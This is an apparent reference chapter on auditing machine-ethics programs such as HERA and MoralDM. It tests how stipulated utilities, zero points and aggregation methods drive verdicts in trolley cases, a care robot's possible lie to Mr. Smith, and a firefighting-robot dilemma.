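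An auditor often can't tell why a designer chose a number, so a better test is to compare two cases with identical outcomes but different causes. For example, the auditor can change one equation in the trolley model so that the five die unless the one dies, as if the sidetrack looped back to the main track and only the person's body could stop the trolley.

| | Side-effect case (published) | Means case (new) |
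|---|---|---|
| The one dies if | the switch is thrown | the switch is thrown |
| The five die if | the switch is not thrown | the one does not die |
| Result of throwing | one dies, five survive | one dies, five survive |
| Result of refraining | one survives, five die | one survives, five die |
| Totals: throw / refrain | 4 / −4 | 4 / −4 |
| Utilitarian verdict on throwing | permissible | permissible |
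| Double-effect verdict on throwing | permissible | forbidden |

The means case and the proof below are original to this reference and are built from HERA's definitions. Let the death of the one person have utility −a and the survival of the five have utility b, where b > a > 0. The utilities of the one person's survival and the five's deaths can take any value. The action itself is neutral, and the bystander intends only that the five survive.

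1. Each option has the same outcomes in both cases. The utilitarian module adds the same numbers, so its verdict on throwing the switch is the same in both.
2. In the side-effect case, double effect permits throwing. The intended result is good, the death doesn't cause it, and the total of the direct consequences is b − a, which is above 0.
3. In the means case, the five would have died if the one had not. A bad consequence therefore causes a good one, and double effect forbids throwing.
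4. Double effect changes its verdict between the cases and the utilitarian module does not. If the utilitarian module permits throwing, they disagree in the means case. If it forbids throwing, they disagree in the side-effect case.

The two modules must therefore disagree in exactly one of the cases. With the published numbers, it is the means case. If the survival of the one counted +10, refraining would total 5 and throwing 4, so the utilitarian module would forbid throwing and the disagreement would move to the side-effect case. Changing the utilities of the four outcomes can move the disagreement but cannot remove it, as long as the utilities keep their signs and the benefit exceeds the harm.

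The proof needs those two assumptions. If survival has a utility of 0, double effect forbids throwing in both cases, and a utilitarian module with suitable numbers could give the same verdicts. The program must also count an avoided death as a consequence, which it already has to do to reach the published trolley verdict.

### The test applied to the lie

Suppose instead that Mr. Smith believes the junkyard story and doesn't care, but the robot's chatter gets him out of his chair. In the model, his motivation now depends on the robot telling the lie rather than on his believing it. He ends up deceived, motivated and healthy in both cases. The following verdicts on lying are again this reference's own.

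| Cost of the false belief | Utilitarian, both versions | Double effect, belief is a means | Double effect, belief is a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| above 0, below 5 | permissible | forbidden | permissible |
| 5 to 10 | permissible | forbidden | forbidden |
| above 10 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

For costs between 0 and 5, the pair behaves exactly like the trolley pair. The false belief violates double effect only when the robot uses it, while the utilitarian module treats both cases the same. The disagreement is therefore a conflict of theories throughout this range, which includes the published cost of 1.

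When the harm is between 5 and 10, the modules disagree whether the false belief is a means or a side effect. They disagree because the proportionality condition compares the harm with the +5 for being healthy, while the utilitarian module compares it with the full gap of 10 between being healthy and not. If the designer scored health at +10 and its absence at 0, both limits would be 10, and the modules would disagree in the side-effect version only at exactly 10. The disagreement in that version therefore reflects the choice of zero point.

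The two theories differ in how they treat deception used as a means, and the pair shows this for any disutility below 5. Whether they also reach different verdicts about Mr. Smith depends on a disutility that nobody has measured.

### Pairs for other theories

Besides varying causes, one can vary the agent's goals, as *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) does in a pair of cases. Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will make Celia happy. If Celia's happiness is his only goal, HERA's Kantian module forbids the gift, since Bob uses Alice without making her happiness one of his goals. If he also aims to make Alice happy, the module permits it. Both women end up happy in both cases, so a sum of well-being can't explain the change in verdict.

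The Kantian module uses no magnitudes at all. It depends only on who is affected, whether the effect is good or bad, what causes what, and which outcomes are goals. But its verdict on the published trolley case still depends on a designer's choice, because Bentzen and Lindner offer two readings of "treated as a means":

- On the narrow reading, a person is treated as a means if something that affects them helps to bring about the agent's goal. The person on the sidetrack isn't, so throwing the switch is permissible.
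- On the wide reading, anyone affected by a direct consequence of the act is treated as a means. The person on the sidetrack is, and doesn't benefit from the goal, so throwing the switch is forbidden.

As this reference applies them, the narrow reading agrees with double effect in the trolley pair, permitting throwing the switch in the side-effect case and forbidding it in the means case, while the wide reading forbids it in both. A utilitarian module could forbid it in both too if it valued the one life above the other five together, so the pair alone doesn't establish a conflict. But if every life must count the same, no admissible assignment makes the utilitarian module forbid throwing the switch, and its disagreement with the wide reading is robust.

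### Can a penalty make the modules agree?

A defender of consequentialising can make the modules agree on both trolley cases by adding a penalty for using a person as a means. Throwing the switch scores 8 points more than refraining, so a penalty above 8 makes the utilitarian module forbid throwing it in the means case. With a penalty of 9, for example, throwing totals −5 and refraining −4. The penalty doesn't apply in the side-effect case, so throwing remains permissible there.

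In HERA, the designer has to do this by putting the −9 on a consequence, because the utilitarian module doesn't count any utility given to the action itself. The designer could add a new consequence, "someone has been used", or score the same death at −1 as a side effect and −10 as a means. Either way, the utility now depends on the causal role of the death, so the designer has written the double-effect rule into the numbers the utilitarian module uses.

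The penalty also fails when enough people are on the main track. With n people there, throwing scores 2n − 2 points more than refraining before the penalty is applied. A penalty of 9 is enough for five people, but for six the gap is 10 and the utilitarian module permits throwing again. For fifty people the penalty would have to exceed 98. Double effect forbids using the one person however many would be saved, and HERA's utilities are integers, so no single penalty can match it for every n. A module with a finite penalty is closer to threshold deontology. For an absolute rule, Dreier's recipe gives the violation a weight that takes priority over everything else, which an ordinary sum of finite numbers can't represent.

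Using a person as a means might make somebody worse off in a way that a utilitarian should count. Relatives may be angrier about it, and strangers may become afraid of bystanders near railway switches. A utilitarian should include such effects as separate consequences, with evidence for their size. But they would have to be very large to justify a penalty above 8. In this model a person's survival is 2 points better than their death, so such a penalty is worth more than four lives.

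### What a claim of conflict must hold fixed

A claim that two modules conflict because of their theories is only as good as the restrictions on the utilities. For a utilitarian and a double-effect module, these four seem to be enough:

1. An outcome has the same utility whatever caused it and whatever the agent intended.
2. Utilities represent well-being. A fact counts only if it makes someone better or worse off.
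3. The designer fixes the admissible range and the zero point before running the modules, and uses them for every case in the comparison.
4. The harm is negative, and the benefit is positive and larger than the harm. Otherwise double effect may forbid both members of a pair, and the pair tests nothing.

No assignment of utility numbers that meets these restrictions makes the two modules agree in both trolley cases.

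Some consequentialists will reject the restriction to well-being. They may hold that a world in which someone is used is worse, even if nobody's life goes worse. A module built on this respectable view might not conflict with double effect here. But most readers wouldn't expect that theory behind the label "utilitarian", so the designer should say which theory the program uses. The trolley pair shows that double effect conflicts with utilitarianism about well-being, but it doesn't show a conflict with every theory that ranks outcomes.

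### Do people find these conflicts hard?

Kuhnert and colleagues divided dilemmas into two types to test their prediction that people find a dilemma harder when the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagree. In Type 1, acting and refraining harm different people, so the utilitarian principle requires acting and the Pareto principle permits either option. In Type 2, everyone harmed by acting would be harmed anyway, so both principles require acting.

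The trolley case is Type 1, as is a case in which doctors can save unborn triplets with a treatment that kills their mother. The boat case is Type 2. The researchers recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them the three possible pairs of these dilemmas. For each pair, participants chose the harder decision, assuming they should aim to save lives, then rated how much harder it was on a scale from 0 to 100.

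| Pair | Chosen as harder | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 and 30 | no significant difference |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 and 22 | p ≤ 0.05 |
| Trolley and boat | 44 and 16 | p ≤ 0.001 |

The pattern is what Kuhnert and colleagues predicted, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. An exact two-sided test, calculated for this reference, gives p = 0.052 for a split of 38 to 22, just above the usual cut-off. The trolley result is much stronger, with p at about 0.0004. The ratings on the 100-point scale didn't differ significantly in any pair. The boat was also the only Type 2 dilemma in the experiment, so people may have found it easier for a reason unrelated to its type. Kuhnert and colleagues had also modelled a hijacked aeroplane as Type 2, but left it out of the comparisons. They call for a replication with balanced materials and a larger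 sample.

The result assumes very little about the utilities. The Pareto principle depends only on their signs, and the utilitarian principle requires only that more deaths be worse. As long as every life counts the same, the two principles disagree about refraining in the trolley case and agree in the boat case, so the disagreement is robust by the definitions above.

Kuhnert and colleagues write that their findings don't depend on whether survival counts as positive or as 0. This holds if a consequence is bad only when its utility is less than 0, but their printed definition also counts a utility of 0 as bad. Under that definition, setting survival at 0 makes the survival of the three passengers a bad consequence of throwing the man overboard. Throwing him then no longer dominates refraining, the Pareto principle permits both, and the boat becomes a Type 1 dilemma. The printed definition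 is probably a slip, because their worked example for the boat counts only the man's death as bad, and Lindner and colleagues print the definition with "less than 0".

The theory behind the study makes a less plausible prediction when the numbers are equal. With one person on each track, the two options tie, so the utilitarian principle permits both, as does the Pareto principle. The principles no longer conflict, so the theory predicts that the dilemma will be about as easy as the boat. With one person against a thousand, the conflict is the same as with one against five. I expect many people would find one against one harder than one against a thousand. An experiment that varied the number of people on each track could show whether people respond to disagreement between the principles or to something simpler, such as whether an act harms someone who would otherwise have been safe.

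The study also doesn't support using an arbitrary pair of modules to detect hard cases. In HERA's published table, double effect and the utilitarian principle both permit throwing the switch and throwing the man off the boat. A robot that hesitated only when those two modules disagreed about whether acting was permissible would have treated the trolley and boat cases alike, although 44 of the 60 participants found the trolley case harder.

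## Act on a fragile verdict and report it

The utilitarian verdict on the lie to Mr. Smith changes if the disutility of the false belief is above 10, and nobody can rule that out. The robot still has to act. Its designer can look for better evidence, switch to a method that works with less precise inputs, let the module return "undetermined" and ask a person, or combine the modules into one overall score.

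The fragile verdict may not affect the robot's behaviour, which is worth checking first. If the robot acts only when every module permits the act, the double-effect module already rules out the lie at any disutility above 0, so the robot behaves the same way whether the number is 1 or 50. The number matters if the robot follows the utilitarian module or hesitates whenever the modules disagree.

### Narrow the range

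New evidence only has to show whether the number is above or below the break-even value. For the lie, that means asking relatives and carers whether being deceived this way would be worse for Mr. Smith than staying unfit.

Sometimes evidence about another input settles the verdict. If honest encouragement worked as often as the lie, the lie would bring no extra health, and the utilitarian module would forbid it for any assigned disutility above 0.

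Evidence is less useful when people agree on the facts but disagree about honesty. The designer may also keep collecting answers until the range falls on the preferred side. Writing down in advance how many people to ask and which answers would change the verdict prevents this.

### Hypothetical retrospection

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson into a program. For each possible outcome of a choice, the agent imagines looking back and considers whether the choice was defensible given what was known at the time. For example, someone who gives up an apple for an even chance of a holiday in Hawaii, and loses, can still defend the choice as a good bet, but someone who took the apple can't defend passing up the holiday in the same way.

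In their main example, a student uses a university's automated library the night before a test. The program can tell from other students' loans which book is useful, but recommending it would misuse their data. The student has a 0.6 chance of using a recommended book, and passes with a probability of 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it. There is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. The procedure has four steps:

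1. List the ways each option could turn out, called branches, with their probabilities. Recommending the book has eight branches and ignoring it has two.
2. Look back from the end of each branch, and assume by default that the option was acceptable.
3. Compare the branch with every branch of the rival option. It loses if the rival branch turned out better and the rival option was also the better prospect beforehand. For a utilitarian, "better prospect" means higher expected utility. For a rule against harm, it means a lower probability of causing harm.
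4. Choose an option whose branches never lose. If there isn't one, add up the probabilities of each option's undefeated branches and choose the option with the highest total.

If passing is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the only branch worth less than 1 is the one where the program ignores the book and the student fails, so the program recommends the book. It still does so if being found out carries a penalty of 1, but not if the penalty is 5. The break-even penalty is 4.8, because recommending the book raises the chance of passing by 0.24 and the chance of being found out by 0.05, and 0.24 ÷ 0.05 = 4.8 (this reference's calculation).

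Plain expected utility has the same break-even value. The option with the highest expected utility never loses a comparison, because no rival was a better prospect. Any option with a lower expected utility has at least one branch that turned out worse than some branch of the best option, so it loses a comparison. By this reference's reasoning, hypothetical retrospection with a single utilitarian scale always picks the option that maximises expected utility, so its verdicts are exactly as fragile as those of plain expected utility.

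The weaker inputs come from other parts of the program. The program accepts probabilities as words and converts them to numbers using a table that Kent drew up for intelligence reports. In that table, "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. If the designer used that phrase for the chance of being found out, the break-even cost could be anywhere from 2 to 12. The phrase avoids false precision, but it leaves the verdict open for any cost in that range.

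Utilities can also be sorted into classes, with anything in a higher class counting immeasurably more than anything in a lower one. If being found out is in the higher class and passing the test is in the lower, the program rejects the book, and nobody has to choose between −1 and −5. But Kolker and colleagues concede that a higher class takes priority however small its probabilities are. As this reference reads the algorithm, the program would reject the book even if the chance of being found out were one in a million. On a single scale, it would reach that verdict only if being found out were more than 240,000 times as bad as passing is good.

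The program can also apply a ban alongside the utilities. When Kolker and colleagues forbid any breach of data protection, every branch of recommending loses, because the breach is certain. Ignoring the book has one undefeated branch, with probability 0.3, so it wins by 0.3 to 0. (The printed algorithm cancels two defeats that point in opposite directions, which would make the score 1 to 0 but leave the choice the same.) The designer's decision to include the ban determines this result, which would stay the same even if the value of passing rose from 1 to 1,000.

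Kolker and colleagues say openly that their framework doesn't yet handle uncertainty about the utilities themselves.

### Orders of magnitude in MoralDM

MoralDM, the program with sacred values mentioned at the start, uses a rougher comparison. A sacred value is one that a community refuses to trade against others. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues built MoralDM to reproduce the choices people make in psychology experiments (*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, 2008). In one test case, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to divert it.

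The program counts one point per life, so diverting the convoy scores 900 and leaving it alone scores −900. It then tests whether the two totals A and B are close, which they are if

|A − B| ≤ k × (the larger of |A| and |B|).

A higher k makes the program less sensitive to quantities. The program starts k at 1 minus the ratio of the two totals' sizes and raises it when a sacred value is at stake. If the totals are then close, the program picks the option that doesn't violate the sacred value. If they are an order of magnitude apart, it picks the higher total. Dehghani and colleagues report that the convoy totals count as close, so the convoy stays on course.

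The printed formulas don't give that result. The totals differ by 1,800 and each has a size of 900, so they can't be close for any k up to 1, and the program should divert the convoy. If only deaths count, at −100 and −1,000, the formulas do match the published decision. The starting k is 0.9, which puts the difference of 900 exactly at the limit, and any increase for a sacred value makes the totals close. But the same thing happens with one death against a million, because k is calculated from the totals it is supposed to compare. Unless another adjustment lowers k again, no number of lives would be enough to divert the convoy. (These calculations are this reference's own.)

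The other adjustments depend on the causal structure of the case, and the published accounts of them conflict. Dehghani and colleagues write that the program becomes more sensitive to quantities when the harm is indirect, while *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes it as becoming less sensitive. An auditor would have to run the code to find out which account is right.

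MoralDM matched people's choices in all eight scenarios of its first test. But people chose the option with the lower total every time, so a program that always did the same would have scored as well, and the result supports the formulas less than the perfect score suggests. In a second test with 12 scenarios, the rules alone gave 8 correct answers. Adding a separate part of MoralDM, which copies decisions from similar cases it has already solved, raised that to 11. Reusing solved cases avoids some new stipulations but can also carry an old one into a new case, so the library of solved cases belongs in the inventory.

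Neither method frees the designer from making judgments:

| Judgment | Hypothetical retrospection | MoralDM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of utilities | needed within each class | needed, with one point per life in the convoy case |
| What takes priority | order of the classes, list of forbidden states | list of sacred values for each culture |
| Probabilities | needed, as numbers or words | none in the convoy case |
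| Cut-offs | none for a utilitarian comparison | k and its adjustments, and how similar a precedent must be |

For the lie, both methods replace the disutility of a false belief with a yes-or-no question, either whether honesty belongs in a higher class than health or whether it is sacred. Relatives could answer that more easily than they could supply a number. But a "yes" means that no ordinary health benefit could justify the lie, which is a stronger claim than assigning any disutility between 0.1 and 100. These inputs are less detailed than a utility, but that doesn't make them easier to defend. The same is true of preferences among facts, which the designers of the drone case used instead of numbers.

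### Return "undetermined" or ask a person

A module can be designed to report a verdict only if the verdict holds throughout the admissible range, and otherwise to return "undetermined". The utilitarian module would return "undetermined" for the lie. This is the most honest response, and it needs no new numbers.

An "undetermined" verdict doesn't tell the robot what to do. A robot that does nothing while it waits has in effect chosen to refrain, which in the lying model leaves Mr. Smith unhealthy. In the burning smart home, there might be no time to wait. And if the designer sets very wide utility ranges, almost every verdict becomes undetermined and somebody else has to decide. An undetermined verdict therefore needs a default action, preferably one that is easy to reverse. For Mr. Smith, that could be honest encouragement.

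One reason Lindner and colleagues gave for building a robot with several theories was that it could ask a person. The robot can't ask Mr. Smith whether to lie to him about the junkyard without spoiling the lie, but it could ask him beforehand whether he minds being tricked into exercising, or ask a relative now. Hearing only that the robot's modules disagree wouldn't help the relative answer, so the robot should explain that the verdict depends on whether the deception would be worse for Mr. Smith than staying unfit.

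The robot can also influence the person's answer. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, by Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, people talked to the robot Immanuel about whether a lie was permissible in a given situation. Immanuel first signalled uncertainty, then disagreed with the participant's view and asked for a justification. This is a good way to study how people react to such a robot, but a robot that relies on the person's answer to settle a fragile verdict should probably record that answer before disagreeing.

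### Combine the theories

Researchers on moral uncertainty treat ethical theories somewhat like rival hypotheses. They give each theory a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. According to *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025), the standard method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, this means multiplying each theory's score by the theory's credence and adding the results, then choosing the option with the highest total.

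A designer might hope that this would dilute a questionable utility. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.4 in the utilitarian module, which favours lying by 9 points in the published model, and 0.6 in a deontological module that penalises the lie by D points. (The calculations from here to the end of the table below are this reference's own.) Lying wins if

0.4 × 9 > 0.6 × D, which means D < 6.

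Dividing all the utilitarian numbers by 10 doesn't change the utilitarian module's verdicts, but the module then favours lying by only 0.9 points, so lying wins overall only if D is below 0.6. Cutting the credence in utilitarianism from 40% to about 6% and keeping the original numbers would have the same effect. The scale of the utilities therefore acts as a second, unstated credence in the overall decision.

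D is another stipulated number, because HERA's double-effect module only permits or forbids an action and doesn't determine how many points a lie should lose. If the designer expresses an absolute ban as a penalty of a million points, the lie loses unless the credence in the deontological module is below about 1 in 110,000. Szabo and Modgil note that maximising expected choiceworthiness is prone to "fanaticism", the established term for cases where a theory with low credence has an outsized influence.

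#### Normalisation and voting

Normalisation puts the modules' scores on a common scale before they are combined. In the simplest version, the designer rescales each module's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Dividing the utilities by 10 then makes no difference. With two options, lying scores 0.4 and honesty 0.6, whatever D is.

One drawback of normalisation is that a module whose scores barely differ between the options has as much influence, for its credence, as one whose scores differ widely. The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the robot could also threaten to withhold Mr. Smith's dinner. The threat gets him moving a little, for a utilitarian total of −4, and the deontological module scores it as ten times as bad as the lie. The lie is now close to the top of the deontological scale, at 0.9, so its combined score rises to 0.4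 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94. Honesty stays at 0.6, and the robot now lies because of an added option that both modules rank below the lie.

Voting uses only each module's ranking, weighted by its credence. A Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, while a majority vote compares options in pairs.

| Method | Published utilities | Utilities divided by 10 | Published utilities, with the threat added |
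|---|---|---|---|
| Credence-weighted sum, with D = 3 | lie | be honest | lie |
| Normalised sum | be honest | be honest | lie |
| Borda count | be honest | be honest | lie |
| Majority vote | be honest | be honest | be honest |

The majority vote has three problems, though it looks the most stable method. With two modules, the one with the higher credence always decides and the other has no effect. With three or more, voting can produce a cycle in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Voting also needs rankings, which some modules don't supply. Kolker and colleagues point out that Ecoffet and Lehman, who had theories vote on an agent's actions, struggled to compare utilitarian scores with deontological judgments that an action is permissible or impermissible.

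A designer who has to combine modules could report the result under at least two of these methods to show whether the verdict depends on the method, as it does for the lie.

#### Credences that depend on the context

Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also reflect how well each theory works in the given situation. In their example, a firefighting robot called FROBO is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. FROBO has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Its utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on a hasty prediction that the blockade will continue, so Szabo and Modgil give utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 for the left room.

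They offer two ways to adjust the credences, either multiplying each credence by the reliability or taking the smaller of the two. The robot then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the left room, the credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.13 by the first method and 0.2 by the second. For the right room, it stays at 0.6 because the robot can reliably predict that the patient will die.

With the second method, the left room scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right room 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. The stipulated values of 1 and 3 determine the choice. Without any adjustment, the left room would score 0.6 and the right room would still win with 1.2. By this reference's calculation, the adjustment would change the choice only if the 3 were replaced by a number between 0.5 and 1.5.

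The method has a stranger consequence. In a second version, FROBO divides its credence between two forms of utilitarianism, and both prefer the left room:

| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The right room wins although each theory ranks the left one higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that both of their adjustment methods can overturn a unanimous preference in this way, though most people take for granted that such a preference should stand. They defend this result as a variant of Simpson's paradox. In the best-known example of the paradox, women had higher admission rates than men in most of the largest departments at Berkeley but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments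 with low admission rates.

The comparison with Berkeley is less reassuring than it seems, because an admission rate has a real zero, while the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. If act utilitarianism's scores were 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, its preference would be just as strong, but the left room would now win by 8.2 to about 3.9 (this reference's calculation). Adding 10 to all of one theory's scores doesn't affect the verdict under ordinary credences, which are the same for every option, but once credences differ between options, any theory's zero point can decide the result.

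A simpler remedy may be for the utilitarian module to represent doubt about the blockade as a probability, since it is doubt about a fact. If the insulin would save 24 people in a lasting blockade, and there is a 10% chance that the blockade lasts, keeping the insulin would save 2.4 lives on average, which is still more than the one patient. FROBO may have good reasons to save the patient, but an unreliable forecast doesn't by itself make utilitarianism less likely to be true.

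### Do explanations expose the numbers?

A robot that explains its verdicts might seem to make much of this auditing unnecessary. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, added such explanations to HERA. Their program writes an ethical principle as a logical formula about the case at hand and searches it for two kinds of reason:

- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict.
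- A necessary reason is a smallest condition without which the verdict would have been different.

They demonstrate this with a trolley case that has one person on each track and a do-no-harm principle, which forbids an action if it causes anything bad. The principle forbids pulling the lever because the second person's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Together, these two facts are a sufficient reason, and each is also a necessary reason. Such necessary parts of a sufficient reason make the most concise explanations, though they don't always exist. If pulling the lever killed two people, either death would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be necessary.

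The method would explain the double-effect verdict on the lie roughly like this (the application is this reference's own): the lie is impermissible because the false belief is bad, health is good, and the false belief causes health. This explanation is useful because it shows the two signs that the verdict depends on, so a listener who thinks a harmless fib isn't bad knows exactly what to dispute.

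But it doesn't include the −1 or the +5, because the logic can only describe something as good, bad or neutral. Lindner and Möllney acknowledge that the logic can't freely compare utilities, and they work through only principles for which the number of people on the track doesn't matter. The utilitarian verdict on the lie depends entirely on comparing utilities, so the published method doesn't explain the numbers that most need explaining.

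Some explanations just repeat an input. Under HERA's deontological principle, refraining from pulling the lever is permissible "because refraining is not morally bad". Refraining counts as not bad because the designer gave it a utility of 0. Lindner and Möllney point out that the same principle permits pulling the lever, contrary to many textbooks, and that a modeller could reverse this by giving the action a negative utility. The robot would then explain that pulling the lever is bad, without saying that the modeller had decided this.

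The printed definition of "bad" also has its sign reversed, so that a utility above 0 counts as bad. Anyone who copies the definitions into a new program will need to correct it. An explanation under double effect takes several minutes on an ordinary computer, even for the one-against-one trolley case, which is too slow for conversation but fast enough for an audit.

The utilitarian module can explain its verdict with a break-even value, as the other modules do with a necessary reason, and this needs no new theory of explanation. The robot could say, "Lying is permissible if being deceived harms Mr. Smith by no more than 10 points, where getting healthy is worth 10. My designer assumed a harm of 1."

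### A report on the lying case

An audit report should let a reader who disagrees with a number work out what would follow from a different one. The entries below are for the published model. For most cases of this size, the completed template should fit on one page.

| Item | Entry for the lying case |
|---|---|
| Options | lie about the junkyard, or refrain; honest encouragement is not modelled |
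| Inputs and sources | false belief −1, healthy +5, not healthy −5; set by Lindner and colleagues, with no source for the sizes |
| Blanks treated as 0 | absence of a false belief, motivation, exercise, the act of lying |
| Probabilities | none; the lie always works and honesty never does |
| Left out | what happens if Mr. Smith discovers the lie |
| Admissible ranges | cost of the false belief: 0 or more, with no agreed upper limit; value of health: above 0, and a doctor could narrow it |
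| When the ranges were set | after the verdicts were published |
| Aggregation rule | utilitarian: sum of everything that holds; double effect: separate conditions, plus a sum of what the act causes |
| Thresholds | utilitarian: no rival has a higher total, so ties pass; double effect: the sum must be above 0 |
| Break-even values | utilitarian: cost of 10, or 5 if the lie works 8 times in 10 and honesty 3 times in 10; double effect: any cost above 0 |
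| Verdicts on lying over the whole range | utilitarian: undetermined; double effect: forbidden at any cost above 0 |
| Type of disagreement | conditional; the modules disagree for costs above 0 and up to 10 |
| Recommended action | don't lie; try honest encouragement and record how often it works |

The entry on timing shows a weakness of this audit, which is that the ranges were chosen when the published verdicts were already known. A sceptical reader should therefore check whether a different upper limit would change the conclusion. Here a limit of 10 or less would make the utilitarian verdict "permissible".

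### Signs of a poor audit

Some problems are visible in a report even to a reader who has no access to the program:

- The designer chose the ranges after seeing the result, and the report doesn't mention it.
- The auditor varied only one input, or varied each in turn and never together.
- Every number has the same range, such as plus or minus 10%. Head counts and guesses about the cost of deception don't deserve the same margin of error.
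- The report gives a percentage of random draws that support the verdict, without the distribution or the break-even value.
- The auditor varied the sizes of the utilities but never the zero point or the blanks, so the test barely touched the double-effect module.
- The report describes a disagreement as robust without stating the range.
- The published numbers and formulas don't reproduce the published verdict, as with MoralDM's convoy.
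- Every verdict survived. This can happen with a good model, but it is also what very narrow ranges produce.
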